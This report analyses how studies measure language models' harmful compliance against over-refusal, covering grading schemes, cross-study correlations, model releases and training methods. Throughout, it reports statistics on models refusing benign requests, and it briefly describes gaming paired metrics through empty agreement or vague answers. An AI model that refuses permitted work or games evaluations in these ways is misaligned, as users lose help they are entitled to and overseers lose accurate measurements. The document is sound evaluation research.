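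Readers also need to know which denominator evaluators used. Every XSTest rate in the May 2026 audit is a whole multiple of 1/450, which suggests that the denominator was all 450 prompts instead of the 250 safe or 200 unsafe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B refused 19 of the 250 safe prompts, or 7.6% instead of the reported 4.22%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 28% of the unsafe prompts instead of the reported 12.4%.

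### Partial help and safe alternatives

Zhan and colleagues also ran their agent on 300 OR-Bench requests. In one, the user asked which harmless compounds, when mixed, would look like a dangerous reaction in a YouTube video. The agent said it would not explain how to imitate dangerous reactions, then offered safe alternatives that would still look impressive. Under OR-Bench's grading instructions, this reply counts as a refusal. But the user had asked for something harmless, and Zhan and colleagues argue that the reply is informative and helpful.

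Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling refusal "a false binary". Evaluators handle it differently, so the same reply can get very different labels. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusals by severity from 1, for no refusal, to 5, for shutting down the conversation. Zhan and colleagues label each reply for safety and, if it is safe, score its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

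| Grading scheme | Label for declining the exact request but offering a useful safe alternative |
|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Full refusal |
| Cui and colleagues | Indirect refusal, which counts as a refusal |
| *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* | Severity 2 out of 5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Safe, helpfulness 3 out of 4 |

Refusal rates and helpfulness scores can support different conclusions. After Zhan and colleagues' training, the agent's refusal rate on the OR-Bench sample rose from 5.4% to 12.1%, while the average helpfulness of its safe replies stayed at 3.49. The refusal rate alone suggests that the training reduced harmful compliance at the expense of more over-refusal. The helpfulness score suggests that some of the new refusals may have been useful redirections, although an average over safe replies can also hide a few users who got much less help.

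Finer scales are harder to apply consistently. Zhan and colleagues' grader matched human safety labels on 89% of 192 replies, but its helpfulness scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.50 with the human scores (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship). Röttger and colleagues also found disagreement over partial refusals. Human readers identified them in 21.6% of Llama 2's replies to safe prompts, while GPT-4 identified them in 5.6%.

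Partial help also makes replies to harmful requests harder to score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses written rules for borderline replies. A disclaimer followed by the dangerous content counts as compliance, while an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the actionable details counts as a refusal. These rules are sensible for harmful requests, but if an evaluator also counts vague answers to benign requests as compliance, the vagueness policy described earlier can score well on both metrics.

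A crude way to game paired metrics is to agree to every request but give no real help. A model that did this may still get a bad harm score because of grading errors. Yang and colleagues found that model graders scored refusals and redirections accurately but overrated the harm of empty agreement, such as a reply that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops. One grader gave such replies an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1, even though it was instructed to treat them as harmless.

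### What the two halves must share

Harmful compliance and over-refusal rates together measure how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones only if both kinds of request cover the same topics. If the harmful requests were all about chemistry and the benign ones all about crime fiction, a model could score perfectly on both rates by refusing all chemistry requests and answering everything else, without distinguishing harmful from harmless requests within either topic.

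XSTest's small edits largely prevent this, as does JailbreakBench, which pairs its harmful requests with benign ones in the same format. Researchers often split such pairs up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures over-refusal with XSTest's safe prompts but takes its harmful prompts from elsewhere instead of using their unsafe counterparts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) includes JailbreakBench's matched requests, but also combines harm scores from some datasets with over-refusal scores from others. Using several datasets broadens coverage, but a difference between the harmful compliance and over-refusal rates may then come from the datasets' different topics.

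The harmful and benign requests also have to be similarly difficult to classify. Suppose an evaluator tests the earlier risk-scoring chatbot, with its threshold at 1, on blatantly harmful requests with an average risk score of 4 instead of 2, and on borderline benign requests with an average of 1 instead of 0. The chatbot refuses 99.9% of the harmful requests and 50% of the benign ones, instead of 84% and 16%, and looks far too cautious. If the developer then raises the threshold to 2.5, the refusal rates become a balanced 93% and 7%, but the chatbot would refuse only 31% of ordinary harmful requests.

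Pairing OR-Bench's hard set of benign requests with its harmful set, as Cui and colleagues do in their main comparison, can mislead evaluators. They selected the hard requests for how often models refuse them, but did not select the harmful requests for how often models answer them. Llama-3-8B refused 6.8% of the main benign set and 69.3% of the hard set, so whether a model looks well balanced can depend on which benign set evaluators use.

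Harmful compliance and over-refusal also need to be measured in the same languages. A model may answer harmful requests in one language that it would refuse in another, so a harm score in Korean is little help in interpreting an over-refusal score in English. The May 2026 audit includes models built for Hindi, Korean, Japanese and Arabic but tests them all in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) tests both harmful requests and over-refusal in several languages.

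The same grader needs to score both harmful compliance and over-refusal, applying the same rules to partial help. Cui and colleagues use phrase matching for their main set of 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 for the hard and harmful sets, so pairing a model's over-refusal on the main set with its score on the harmful set combines results from two graders. Even with a single grader, evaluators need to record how much help each reply gives, because a cautious partial answer can be the right response to a harmful request but a poor one to its benign counterpart.

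## Have newer models improved on both harm and over-refusal, or traded one for the other?

Newer models have usually improved on one score and got worse on the other. The loss has often been smaller than a simple change in the refusal threshold would cause, which suggests that the models did get better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Clear improvements on both scores are rarer. Studies that compare many models seem to disagree about whether there is a trade-off.

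### Three correlations

Cui and colleagues ran 32 models on OR-Bench's hard benign requests and its harmful ones. Models that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, reported 0.836 for newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the May 2026 audit of open-weight models, found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance and called them "effectively orthogonal", meaning neither predicts the other.

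| Study | What it correlates with over-refusal | Type | Reported | Same sign for all: positive means a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests | Rank | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Deniz and colleagues | Handling harmful requests safely | Rank | 0.836 | 0.84 |
| *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | Harmful compliance | Linear | −0.032 | 0.03 |

The studies use opposite sign conventions. The first two correlate over-refusal with good behaviour on harmful requests, so a trade-off gives a positive number, while the audit correlates it with bad behaviour, so a trade-off gives a negative one. Flipping the sign can't explain the disagreement, because −0.03 and 0.03 are both close to zero. The figures below all use the convention in the last column.

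The audit's use of Pearson's correlation explains more of the difference from the other two studies. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a single extreme point can dominate it. The extreme point here is Airavata, a model built for Hindi, which refused 40.70% of benign requests and still gave unsafe help on 11.70% of harmful ones. No other model in the audit refused more than 11.12% of the benign requests. Without Airavata, the published scores give a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.03. A rank correlation, which the other two studies use, is about 0.31 even with Airavata included. With only 21 models, the 95% interval around 0.03 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so the audit is compatible with a moderate trade-off.

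Many of the audit's scores are also too close to zero to rank. Ten of the 21 models gave unsafe help on fewer than 1% of the harmful requests, and five of those never did. The audit reports a margin of error of ±0.00 for those five, but a model with no unsafe replies to about 600 requests could still have a true rate of up to 0.5%. The order of the ten safest models therefore depends on a few replies, and random ordering moves a correlation closer to zero.

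### Harder prompts and different harm scores

The audit used OR-Bench's main set of benign requests, while Cui and colleagues used the hard set for their correlation, and differences in refusal threshold are easier to see on hard prompts. Suppose one developer sets the threshold of the risk-scoring chatbot from earlier sections at 0 and another sets it at 1. If the benign requests are easy, with an average risk score of −2, the two chatbots refuse 2.3% and 0.1% of them, a gap that grading errors could hide. If the requests are borderline, with an average of 1, the chatbots refuse 84% and 50%.

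The selection of the hard set probably raised the 0.89 figure, because two of the models whose refusals defined the set, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-2-70B, also refused most of the harmful requests.

Deniz and colleagues avoided part of this problem by shaping the test with different models from the ones they ranked. Their software generates new prompts, harmful ones from a database of real AI incidents and benign ones from Wikipedia. It then favours prompts on which a separate group of models disagree. A prompt's value for separating models is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of that group that handles it well. This value is highest when half succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. The final test has 1,768 safety prompts and 684 benign ones. On the new safety prompts, the best and worst of the 24 models differed by 47.7 percentage points, compared with 14.1 on an existing leaderboard's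 fixed tests.

Deniz and colleagues publish scores for the same 24 models on both the new prompts and the fixed tests, which shows how much the prompts matter. Across all 24 models, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal is 0.77 on the new prompts and 0.06 on the fixed tests. (The published figure of 0.836 for the new prompts matches the 20 models that remain without the Gemma 3 family.) The same models can therefore show a strong trade-off or almost none, depending on the test.

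Most of that difference probably comes from what the leaderboard counts as safety. It averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two that check whether its replies contain flagged language. Models that did well on the new safety prompts tended to do well on the refusal tests but badly on the language checks. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, handled 98% to 99% of the new harmful prompts safely but scored only about 42% on one of the language checks. Averaging the two kinds of test therefore hides much of the information about refusals, including how closely they track over-refusal.

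The three correlation studies also define a safe reply differently. Cui and colleagues count only refusals as safe, so both of their scores measure how readily a model refuses. The other two studies also count a harmless answer to a harmful request as safe.

Even so, 0.836 may be too high. One topic in the SSP-Bench safety set is "Over-refusal on ambiguous cultural or religious satire", and its prompts include a request for a comedy routine that teases wedding traditions without offending anyone. A harmless joke should count as a safe reply, but a strict grader might mark it unsafe. To the extent that the safety set contains requests like this, refusing borderline requests improves the safety score and worsens over-refusal almost by definition. Two annotators checked 200 of the safety prompts and disagreed with each other or with the assigned label on 13, mostly about whether a request was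 borderline or clearly unsafe.

### Which models are in the comparison

The rest of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, because differences in discrimination can hide the trade-off that differences in threshold create.

Four models from the audit show how much discrimination varied. The last two columns give the signal-detection measures introduced earlier, $d'$ for discrimination and $c$ for the threshold. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily. Both values are approximate because any reply to a harmful request that isn't unsafe counts as a refusal.

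| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B appear to trade harm against over-refusal, and most of the difference between them is in the refusal threshold. Airavata and Qwen-2.5-7B have similar thresholds but very different discrimination ($d'$). Qwen-2.5-7B beats Llama-3-8B on both scores, but its 0.16% unsafe-reply rate corresponds to about one reply, so its $d'$ could easily be lower than estimated.

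The audit concludes from such cases that the two failures "do not trade off in any predictable way". That is a fair description of the 21 models as a group, but it doesn't imply that a developer could make any one of them comply with fewer harmful requests without also making it refuse more benign ones.

### The frontier that one developer faces

The original version of the example chatbot refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of benign ones. The improved version, with a cautious threshold of 0.5, refuses 99% and 31%. Without improving the chatbot, the developer of the original could reach 99% only by lowering the threshold to −0.5, which would make it refuse 69% of benign requests. The 15-point increase in both rates between the two versions therefore doesn't measure the trade-off available with the original.

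The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. If the improved chatbot had its threshold at 1.5, it would refuse 93% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones. The safer of the two chatbots would then also over-refuse less, although each developer would still face a trade-off.

Tracing a developer's own frontier requires changing one model and measuring it again. Cui and colleagues did this by adding a system prompt that told models to be both helpful and safe. In the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the prompt raised refusals of harmful requests from about 62% to roughly 97%, and refusals of hard benign ones from 12.7% to roughly 68%. The model's $d'$ was 1.45 before and 1.42 after, so the prompt moved it almost exactly along its frontier. The same prompt made Mistral Large refuse around 20 points more harmful requests and only 10 points more benign ones. The amount of over-refusal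 that came with extra safety therefore differed greatly between the two models, and it can't be calculated for either from a correlation of 0.89.

### Releases from 2023 and 2024

Cui and colleagues also compared successive releases and describe several as trades. Three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4%, 38.4% and 12.7% of the hard benign requests, while becoming more willing to answer harmful ones. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2024, also refused 12.7% of the hard benign requests but was much safer than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is a joint improvement under the definition used here, since safety improved and over-refusal stayed the same.

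The scores suggest that the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 was better than a pure trade-off, although it has been described as one. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of the hard benign requests and answered 5% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.0% and answered 9%. If Meta had only raised the threshold for refusing until Llama-3-8B refused 31.0% of the benign requests, the model would have answered about 26% of the harmful ones.

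The hard set probably flatters the newer model, because one of the models whose refusals defined the set was Llama-3-70B. The audit's results on the main set don't have this problem, and they point the same way:

| Model | Benign requests refused | Unsafe help on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
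| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Over-refusal fell by two-thirds from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, and the small rise in harmful compliance is within the margin of error. Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B gave unsafe help far less often than Qwen-1.5-7B but refused more than three times as many benign requests. Qwen-2.5-7B then brought over-refusal back down and kept the safety gain, so it improved on Qwen-1.5-7B on both measures.

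These figures fit poorly with the audit's conclusion that refusal behaviour is stable within model families. The audit bases that conclusion on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about hate speech, on which over-refusal rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the rate was 17.08% in Llama-3-8B, which came between those two models. The audit also found no statistically significant difference between families in over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14).

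Google's Gemini models became more cautious in the same period. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of OR-Bench's hard benign requests, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% and was significantly safer. But Gemini 1.5 Pro was another of the models used to build the hard set, so the 88.0% is weak evidence of how often it refused ordinary requests.

### Newer models on the same test

Comparing recent generations is easier with Deniz and colleagues' data, because they gave old and new models the same prompts.

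| Change | Harmful requests handled safely | Benign requests refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 68.0% to 96.9% | 3.9% to 7.2% | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5 | 99.3% to 93.2% | 32.2% to 3.2% | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 72.0% to 68.6% | 1.6% to 0.4% | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 85.5% to 80.0% | 0.3% to 2.0% | 3.8 to 2.9 |

None of these changes improved both scores. OpenAI's newer model is far safer but somewhat more likely to refuse benign requests. Anthropic's newer model over-refuses a tenth as often but scores six points lower on safety. In both cases $d'$ rose, so the developers seem to have made their models better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones and then changed the threshold for refusing. With a threshold change alone, GPT-4o would have had to refuse about 36% of the benign requests to match GPT-5's safety score,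 much more than GPT-5 does.

xAI's change is smaller. Grok 4 refused about 3 of the 684 benign prompts where Grok 3 had refused about 11, and a difference of eight prompts is thin evidence for better discrimination. Its successor, Grok 4.1, scored almost the same as Grok 4 on both measures.

There is also reason for caution about the larger changes, because the comparisons may mix a change of generation with a change of size. In a list of the models SSP-Bench shares with another leaderboard, "GPT-5" is the mini version and "Claude-4.5" is Haiku, Anthropic's small model, while Claude 3.5 is the mid-sized Sonnet.

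SSP-Bench also contains two sets of safety rates that don't match, although both supposedly come from the same main grader. The second set puts GPT-4o at 42.0% instead of 68.0%, and Claude 4.5 at 89.1% instead of 93.2%. With these rates, OpenAI's gain is still large, but Claude's rise in $d'$ shrinks to about 0.1. Gemma 3 27B handles 85.5% of harmful requests safely in one set and 13.5% in the other, so Google's newer open-weight model is either a little less safe than Gemma 3 or much safer.

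A second grading model, Meta's LlamaGuard 4, ranked the models in nearly the same order but rated far more of their replies safe. It rated 92.6% of GPT-4o's replies safe and 99.2% of GPT-5's. Claude's rate fell only from 100% to 99.4%, which would suggest that its over-refusal fell tenfold with very little loss of safety. LlamaGuard's rates are higher partly because its fixed policy has no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation.

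The clearest joint improvement in the data comes from larger models rather than newer ones. OpenAI released two open-weight models together, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger one handled more harmful requests safely (99.4% against 97.1%) and refused fewer benign ones (12.7% against 21.8%). It was also safer when scored with LlamaGuard. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the 122-billion-parameter model refused 16.4% of benign requests and the 4-billion-parameter model refused 21.3%, while their safety was almost equal.

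Larger models don't always do better on both harm and over-refusal. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model refused fewer benign requests than the smallest but was less safe in the main results. Deniz and colleagues found that the largest model often opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full.

Google's and Meta's main models appear to have traded safety for fewer refusals. Gemini 3 refused none of the benign prompts but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, from late 2024, refused 1.3% of the benign prompts and handled 51.7% of the harmful ones safely, the lowest safety score of all 24 models. Both companies had previously released some of the models most prone to refuse OR-Bench's hard requests. Because the earlier and later models were scored on different tests, the results don't show how much their ability to tell harmful requests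 from benign ones changed.

### OpenAI's Safety Pareto chart

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. The evidence is the "Safety Pareto" chart in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which plots the rate of handling harmful requests safely against helpfulness on legitimate requests. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss.

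This is better evidence than two scores from separate announcements because OpenAI compares the models within a single evaluation and runs its safety tests without the safeguards it adds in its products. A model could not score well on both helpfulness and safety by refusing everything or by answering everything.

The choice of test cases may still favour the newest model. OpenAI builds its main tests of harmful requests around real conversations in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. Suppose two models are equally good, and each fails on a random 10% of requests. If a developer builds a test from the first model's failures, the first model scores 0% on it and the second scores 90%. The effect is smaller in real tests, because they pool cases from several models and a model may do better on a second attempt, but it could still explain part of a new model's lead. OpenAI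 acknowledges the effect for a separate set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), saying it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to do worse because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

OpenAI's scores are hard to trace further back. The company introduced the harder tests because models had nearly reached the maximum on its earlier ones, leaving little room to show improvement. It also changed its main measure. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used "not_unsafe", which checks that a reply contains nothing its policies disallow. For Astra it reports a safe completion rate, which covers the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. The improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra therefore doesn't show whether each earlier model also improved on both harm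 and over-refusal.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk, which could improve both scores without making the model better at judging requests. Suppose flagged users send half of all harmful requests to the original example chatbot but only 5% of benign ones. With a threshold of 0 for flagged users and 1.2 for everyone else, the chatbot refuses 88% of harmful requests and 13% of benign ones, compared with 84% and 16% under a single threshold of 1. The improvement is real, but it comes from knowing more about the user and depends on flagging the right people.

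OpenAI has also openly accepted some over-refusal to reduce harm. It says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, which include protections outside the model, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It acknowledges that they can get in the way of benign users, and lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Independent testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows how quickly a model's refusal of harmful requests can increase. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of the model for OpenAI, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a variant without outside classifiers that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The change could mean that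 the model had learned to recognise these requests, or that it had become more likely to refuse anything about biology. To tell which, evaluators would need to give both variants a matched set of benign biology questions.

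## Which training methods improve both scores?

Successive releases from one company usually differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them can't show which change improved a score. A controlled comparison uses the same starting model and changes only the safety training. In some of these comparisons both scores improved, mostly when the training favored useful, safe replies over refusals.

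### Helpful-and-harmless training

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports an early comparison of this kind. Crowdworkers talked to a chatbot and chose between two replies at each turn. Those who wanted ordinary help picked the more helpful reply, and those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained preference models to predict these choices and used the predictions as the chatbot's reward.

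A preference model trained only on the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance on the harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Training on a mixture of both datasets largely solved this, especially in large models. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest preference model and by 1.5% in their largest. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones.

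Chatbots trained on human choices about both helpfulness and harmlessness were much less harmful than chatbots trained on helpfulness alone, and crowdworkers still rated the former as very helpful. Anthropic trained both types of chatbot again for comparison in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human judgments of harm with a model's.

Some early versions of the chatbot were so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had optimised harmlessness too hard and helpfulness too little. A model can get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising a sensitive request and replying "I can't answer that". The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, which taught the chatbot what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a dangerous request looks like. The researchers had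 hoped for a "hostage negotiator" that explains the danger and tries to talk the user out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts reduced the evasiveness but couldn't supply the missing examples.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training, published in August 2025, rewards that kind of reply directly. Earlier OpenAI models such as o3 had learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much this depended on wording. o3 answered in full when asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic material remotely, but refused a blunter request for the same information. Many questions about biology and computer security are similarly "dual-use", meaning that a general answer is safe but a detailed one could help someone cause harm.

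Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns from examples in which a reasoning model consults OpenAI's safety policy before answering. Depending on the request, the example answers in full, gives general guidance without operational detail, or declines and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

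where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe or definite policy violation gets $s = 0$, full compliance gets $s = 1$, and borderline violations fall in between. A reply can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

With invented scores for one dual-use request, the formula works like this:

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
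|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Neither degenerate policy earns a high reward. A model also can't make up for dangerous answers to some requests by refusing others, because the formula applies to each reply separately. A model that gave full instructions half the time and bare refusals the other half would average 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, but its average reward would be only 0.05.

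Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while "strictly adhering" to the policy, but a product penalizes violations without strictly ruling them out. The last row shows this weakness: extra helpfulness can make up for a minor violation, though never for a severe one.

For the controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two models similar to o4-mini with the same architecture, data and amount of safety training, but taught one to refuse and the other to use safe-completions. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. They tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. An automated grader labelled each reply safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

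| User's apparent intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe replies | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 points safer, and more helpful |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points safer, and much more helpful |

The dual-use row shows the clearest joint improvement, since both scores rose and only the safety training differed. Helpfulness also rose sharply on malicious prompts, but a model can gain two points there while still declining every request, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. Better refusals may please users, but they don't show that the model recognises benign requests any better. The benign and dual-use rows test over-refusal more directly, and the gains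 there were small.

The safe-completion model also did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, because unsafe replies from safe-completion models were generally less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

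### Removing the helpfulness reward

Safe-completion training changed several things at once, including the example replies. Zhan and colleagues ran a narrower test with SafeSearch, the method they used to train their search agent. An unsafe reply to a safety prompt earned −1.5, while a safe one earned its helpfulness score, from 1 to 4. To see what the helpfulness score contributed, they ran an ablation in which they retrained the agent with a reward of 4 for every safe reply, helpful or not.

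| Agent | OR-Bench requests refused | Harmful replies on OR-Bench | Helpfulness of safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.4% | 10.7% | 3.49 |
| SafeSearch | 12.1% | 6.6% | 3.49 |
| SafeSearch without the helpfulness reward | 27.3% | 5.3% | 2.96 |

Removing the helpfulness reward more than doubled refusals, with little sign that it made the model safer. The difference in harmful replies on OR-Bench was within the margin of error. On three sets of harmful requests, the training grader labelled 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9% of the full version's replies harmful, compared with 2.6%, 1.6% and 1.9% without the helpfulness reward.

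The rewards explain why. Suppose the agent could attempt a fully helpful reply that has a probability $p$ of turning out unsafe. Leaving aside a small separate reward for safe search queries, the attempt earns on average

$$4(1-p) - 1.5p = 4 - 5.5p.$$

With the helpfulness reward, an outright refusal earns 1, so the attempt is better whenever $p$ is below 55%. With the flat reward, a refusal earns 4, so refusing is better if there is any risk. Like an over-refusal score in an evaluation, the helpfulness score in training prevents a model from earning full marks by refusing everything. The agents had the same starting model and training prompts, so these can't explain the extra refusals.

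The 55% threshold depends heavily on the penalty. If the penalty for an unsafe reply were 20 points instead of 1.5, the attempt would be worthwhile only when $p$ was below 12.5%. Even the full version refused more OR-Bench requests than the untrained agent, so the helpfulness reward reduced but did not eliminate the over-refusal that came with safety training.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter reward, which gives a reply 1 if it is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. A second model reads each reply and suggests changes. Part of this second model's reward rises when the revision does better than the original and falls when it does worse. Harmful replies to adversarial prompts fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%.

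Training accounts for only part of the improvement, because prompting two untrained models to work this way already reduced both rates, although the second model intervened too often. The trained feedback did better than stock sentences based on the correct labels, which suggests that detailed advice matters as well as the verdict. The second model stays in use after training, so these figures are for two models working together.

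### Defences that trade one score for the other

Training a model only to avoid harm often makes it refuse more benign requests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their own method of retraining models to resist jailbreaks with seven existing ones. On Llama-3-8B, all seven existing methods reduced the share of attacks that succeeded but increased over-refusal. One of them, RB, cut attack success to 5.46%, but the retrained model refused 75.96% of the benign test requests.

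Each cell gives attack success first and over-refusal second:

| Model | Original | RB | Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% / 40.3% | 5.5% / 76.0% | 8.6% / 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% / 13.5% | 4.0% / 81.1% | 12.2% / 21.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.1% / 15.1% | 7.9% / 64.9% | 17.1% / 14.8% |

RB did worse than simply lowering the models' refusal thresholds would have. Under the signal-detection model from earlier sections, lowering Llama's threshold enough to match RB's attack success would raise over-refusal to about 60%, compared with 76% under RB. The estimates for Mistral and Qwen are 71% and 30%, also below RB's rates. These estimates are rough because each rate averages several tests, but they suggest that RB made the models worse at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

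Zhang, Chen and colleagues trace the problem to how models represent requests internally. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. These classifiers labeled most of the benign requests from OR-Bench as harmful. Training that changes how a model represents every harmful request will therefore tend to affect borderline benign requests too.

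The method gives less weight to the harmful examples that most resemble borderline benign ones. It also inserts the start of a harmful answer before the refusal in examples of good refusals, so that the model learns to refuse with more context. This improved both scores on Llama. On Mistral, it improved safety but raised over-refusal to 21%, which was still better than changing the threshold alone, which would have raised it to about 49%. On Qwen, it changed very little.

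Other researchers have tried to teach the distinction through their choice of training examples. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports matched experiments on Qwen3-8B, some of which added benign prompts with dangerous-looking wording to a training set of refusals. These additions reduced both over-refusal on XSTest and unsafe replies to harmful requests. Adding general examples of compliance as well lowered over-refusal further but raised the rate of unsafe replies, as a change of threshold would.

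*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compares standard safety training with training meant to give the model a helpful but safe role. On XSTest's safe prompts, Llama-3.1-8B fully complied 54.0% of the time after role training, compared with 30.0% after standard training. A small Qwen3 model fully refused 27.2% of the time after role training, compared with 40.0% after standard training. However, the comparison leaves out the original models, which already answered most benign requests. It therefore shows that role training does less damage than standard safety training, but not that either method improves on the original models.

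### Deciding before reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, which can make them less safe. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that DeepSeek-R1 models were much safer with the chain of thought switched off. Their method, PreSafe, teaches a model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts reasoning.

The researchers first record which requests a safer model refuses, such as the same model with reasoning switched off, and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then add a simple extra output to the reasoning model and train it to match the classifier's predictions. This output uses only what the model has computed before the chain of thought begins. The training changes the model's internal representations as well as the extra output. The researchers also train the model on example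 answers and refusals, and they remove the extra output when training ends.

| Model | Benign requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4.0%, 11.4% | 34.0%, 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 4.4%, 7.0% | 47.1%, 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8%, 8.8% | 49.4%, 95.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.8%, 10.4% | 74.0%, 97.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.8%, 10.8% | 73.6%, 95.5% |
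| Skywork 7B | 9.0%, 13.8% | 33.0%, 93.0% |

Both Qwen3 models improved on both scores, although for the 8B model the benign difference is only five requests out of 500. The other four models became somewhat more likely to refuse benign requests, but much less so than a change of threshold would predict. Such a change would have made the 7B DeepSeek model refuse about 61% of benign requests, instead of 11.4%. With R2D, a rival method, the six models refused between 37% and 72% of benign requests.

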